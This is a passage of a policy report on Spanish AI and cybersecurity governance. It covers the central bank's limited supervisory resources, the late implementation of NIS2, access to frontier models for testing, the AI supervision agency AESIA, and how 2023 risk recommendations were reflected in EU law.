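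The Banco de España has limited means to deal with this. It has set up a working group on AI and was hiring 25 specialists to develop AI tools for its own supervision. But it has about 3,475 staff, compared with 10,255 at the Bundesbank. Its governor, José Luis Escrivá, has said that it has only 5% of the technological resources of its larger counterparts in the euro area, although it holds 12% of the European Central Bank's capital.

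Some defensive measures do not depend on access to frontier models. DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires designated banks to undergo realistic simulated attacks every three years and to finish the first round by January 2028. That schedule looks slow if a model can find serious flaws in days, but a supervisor can ask for repairs sooner.

Outside finance, Spain is late in implementing NIS2, an EU directive that requires important companies and public services to manage cyber risks and report incidents. Spain could have passed the necessary national law itself, but it missed the October 2024 deadline. The Commission sent a formal warning in May 2025, and according to Rodríguez Fernández, Spain had still not published the law by mid-2026.

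INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, handled 122,223 incidents in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Banks accounted for 34% of the 401 cases that affected organisations covered by NIS2. These figures show that Spanish institutions were already under pressure before Mythos existed, but not how many attackers used AI. The total also depends partly on how many victims report incidents.

Spain's delay over NIS2 is a more serious failing than its lack of early access to Mythos. Anthropic and the US government controlled access to the model, but Spain's government and parliament were responsible for the cybersecurity law, which would help against attackers whatever model they used.

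### Agreements and a national evaluator

Spain's invitation to use Mythos came through the EU, not through an agreement of its own with Anthropic. In April 2024 the government agreed to work with IBM on Spanish-language models, but that agreement was about building AI. A similar one would not let Spanish officials test another company's frontier model for dangerous abilities.

Rodríguez Fernández wants pre-release testing to be compulsory for frontier models offered to the most important banks. He names the British and American institutes as the evaluators, which would leave Spain dependent on other countries' tests. He also says the Banco de España should be among the bodies told about new capabilities in good time.

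A Spanish institute would reduce this dependence, but it would be hard to build. AESIA had about 30 staff in total at the end of 2025, fewer than the AI Office has for evaluating models alone. A small new body would compete for the same specialists and would have no legal right to test a model. Lending Spanish researchers to the AI Office would bring results sooner. The main argument against relying on Brussels is that the AI Office struggled to get access to models in 2026. A national institute on good terms with a developer might sometimes get access to a model first, as the British one did.

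### The claim to European leadership

The government has often described Spain as a pioneer. *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) pointed to the EU's first AI sandbox, the supervision agency and the approval of the AI Act during Spain's presidency of the Council. A year later López called Spain the first country in the EU for AI regulation.

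The claim is mostly right about dates. Rodríguez Fernández also credits Spain with the first national AI supervision agency in the EU. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act under the Spanish presidency, although the EU adopted it only in 2024. But he concludes that Spain's supervisors have most of the authority they need and too few resources. He may overstate their authority, since he says AESIA has had full powers to impose fines since August 2025, and the government's own bill suggests otherwise.

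Starting early also had a drawback, because the sandbox prepared companies for rules for high-risk AI that the EU then postponed. The duties on frontier models, which the sandbox had not tested, began to apply first.

Some people had asked for a different emphasis. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023), a report by an organisation that studies global catastrophic risks, made nine recommendations with the Spanish sandbox particularly in mind. EU law and the Code have since taken up several of them, in some cases only in part:

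| Recommendation in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Use training compute to identify frontier systems | The Act uses compute to place models in the stricter tier |
| Have outsiders audit frontier systems | The Code generally requires outside evaluation of systemic-risk models; participants in the Spanish sandbox assessed themselves |
| Create a network of professionals to look for possible misuse | The Act requires adversarial testing but leaves the provider to organise it |
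| Collect serious incidents in a database and publish an annual report | Providers of systemic-risk models report to the AI Office in confidence |
| Bring foundation models under the Act | The Act covers them, with stricter duties for those that pose systemic risks |

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales was right to put frontier models at the centre, and its most important proposals needed a European authority to carry them out. But the annual report it proposed would cover high-risk systems, many of which Spanish authorities will supervise from December 2027. AESIA could collect the incidents that companies report to those authorities and publish what went wrong, without waiting for the Commission to do the same for models.
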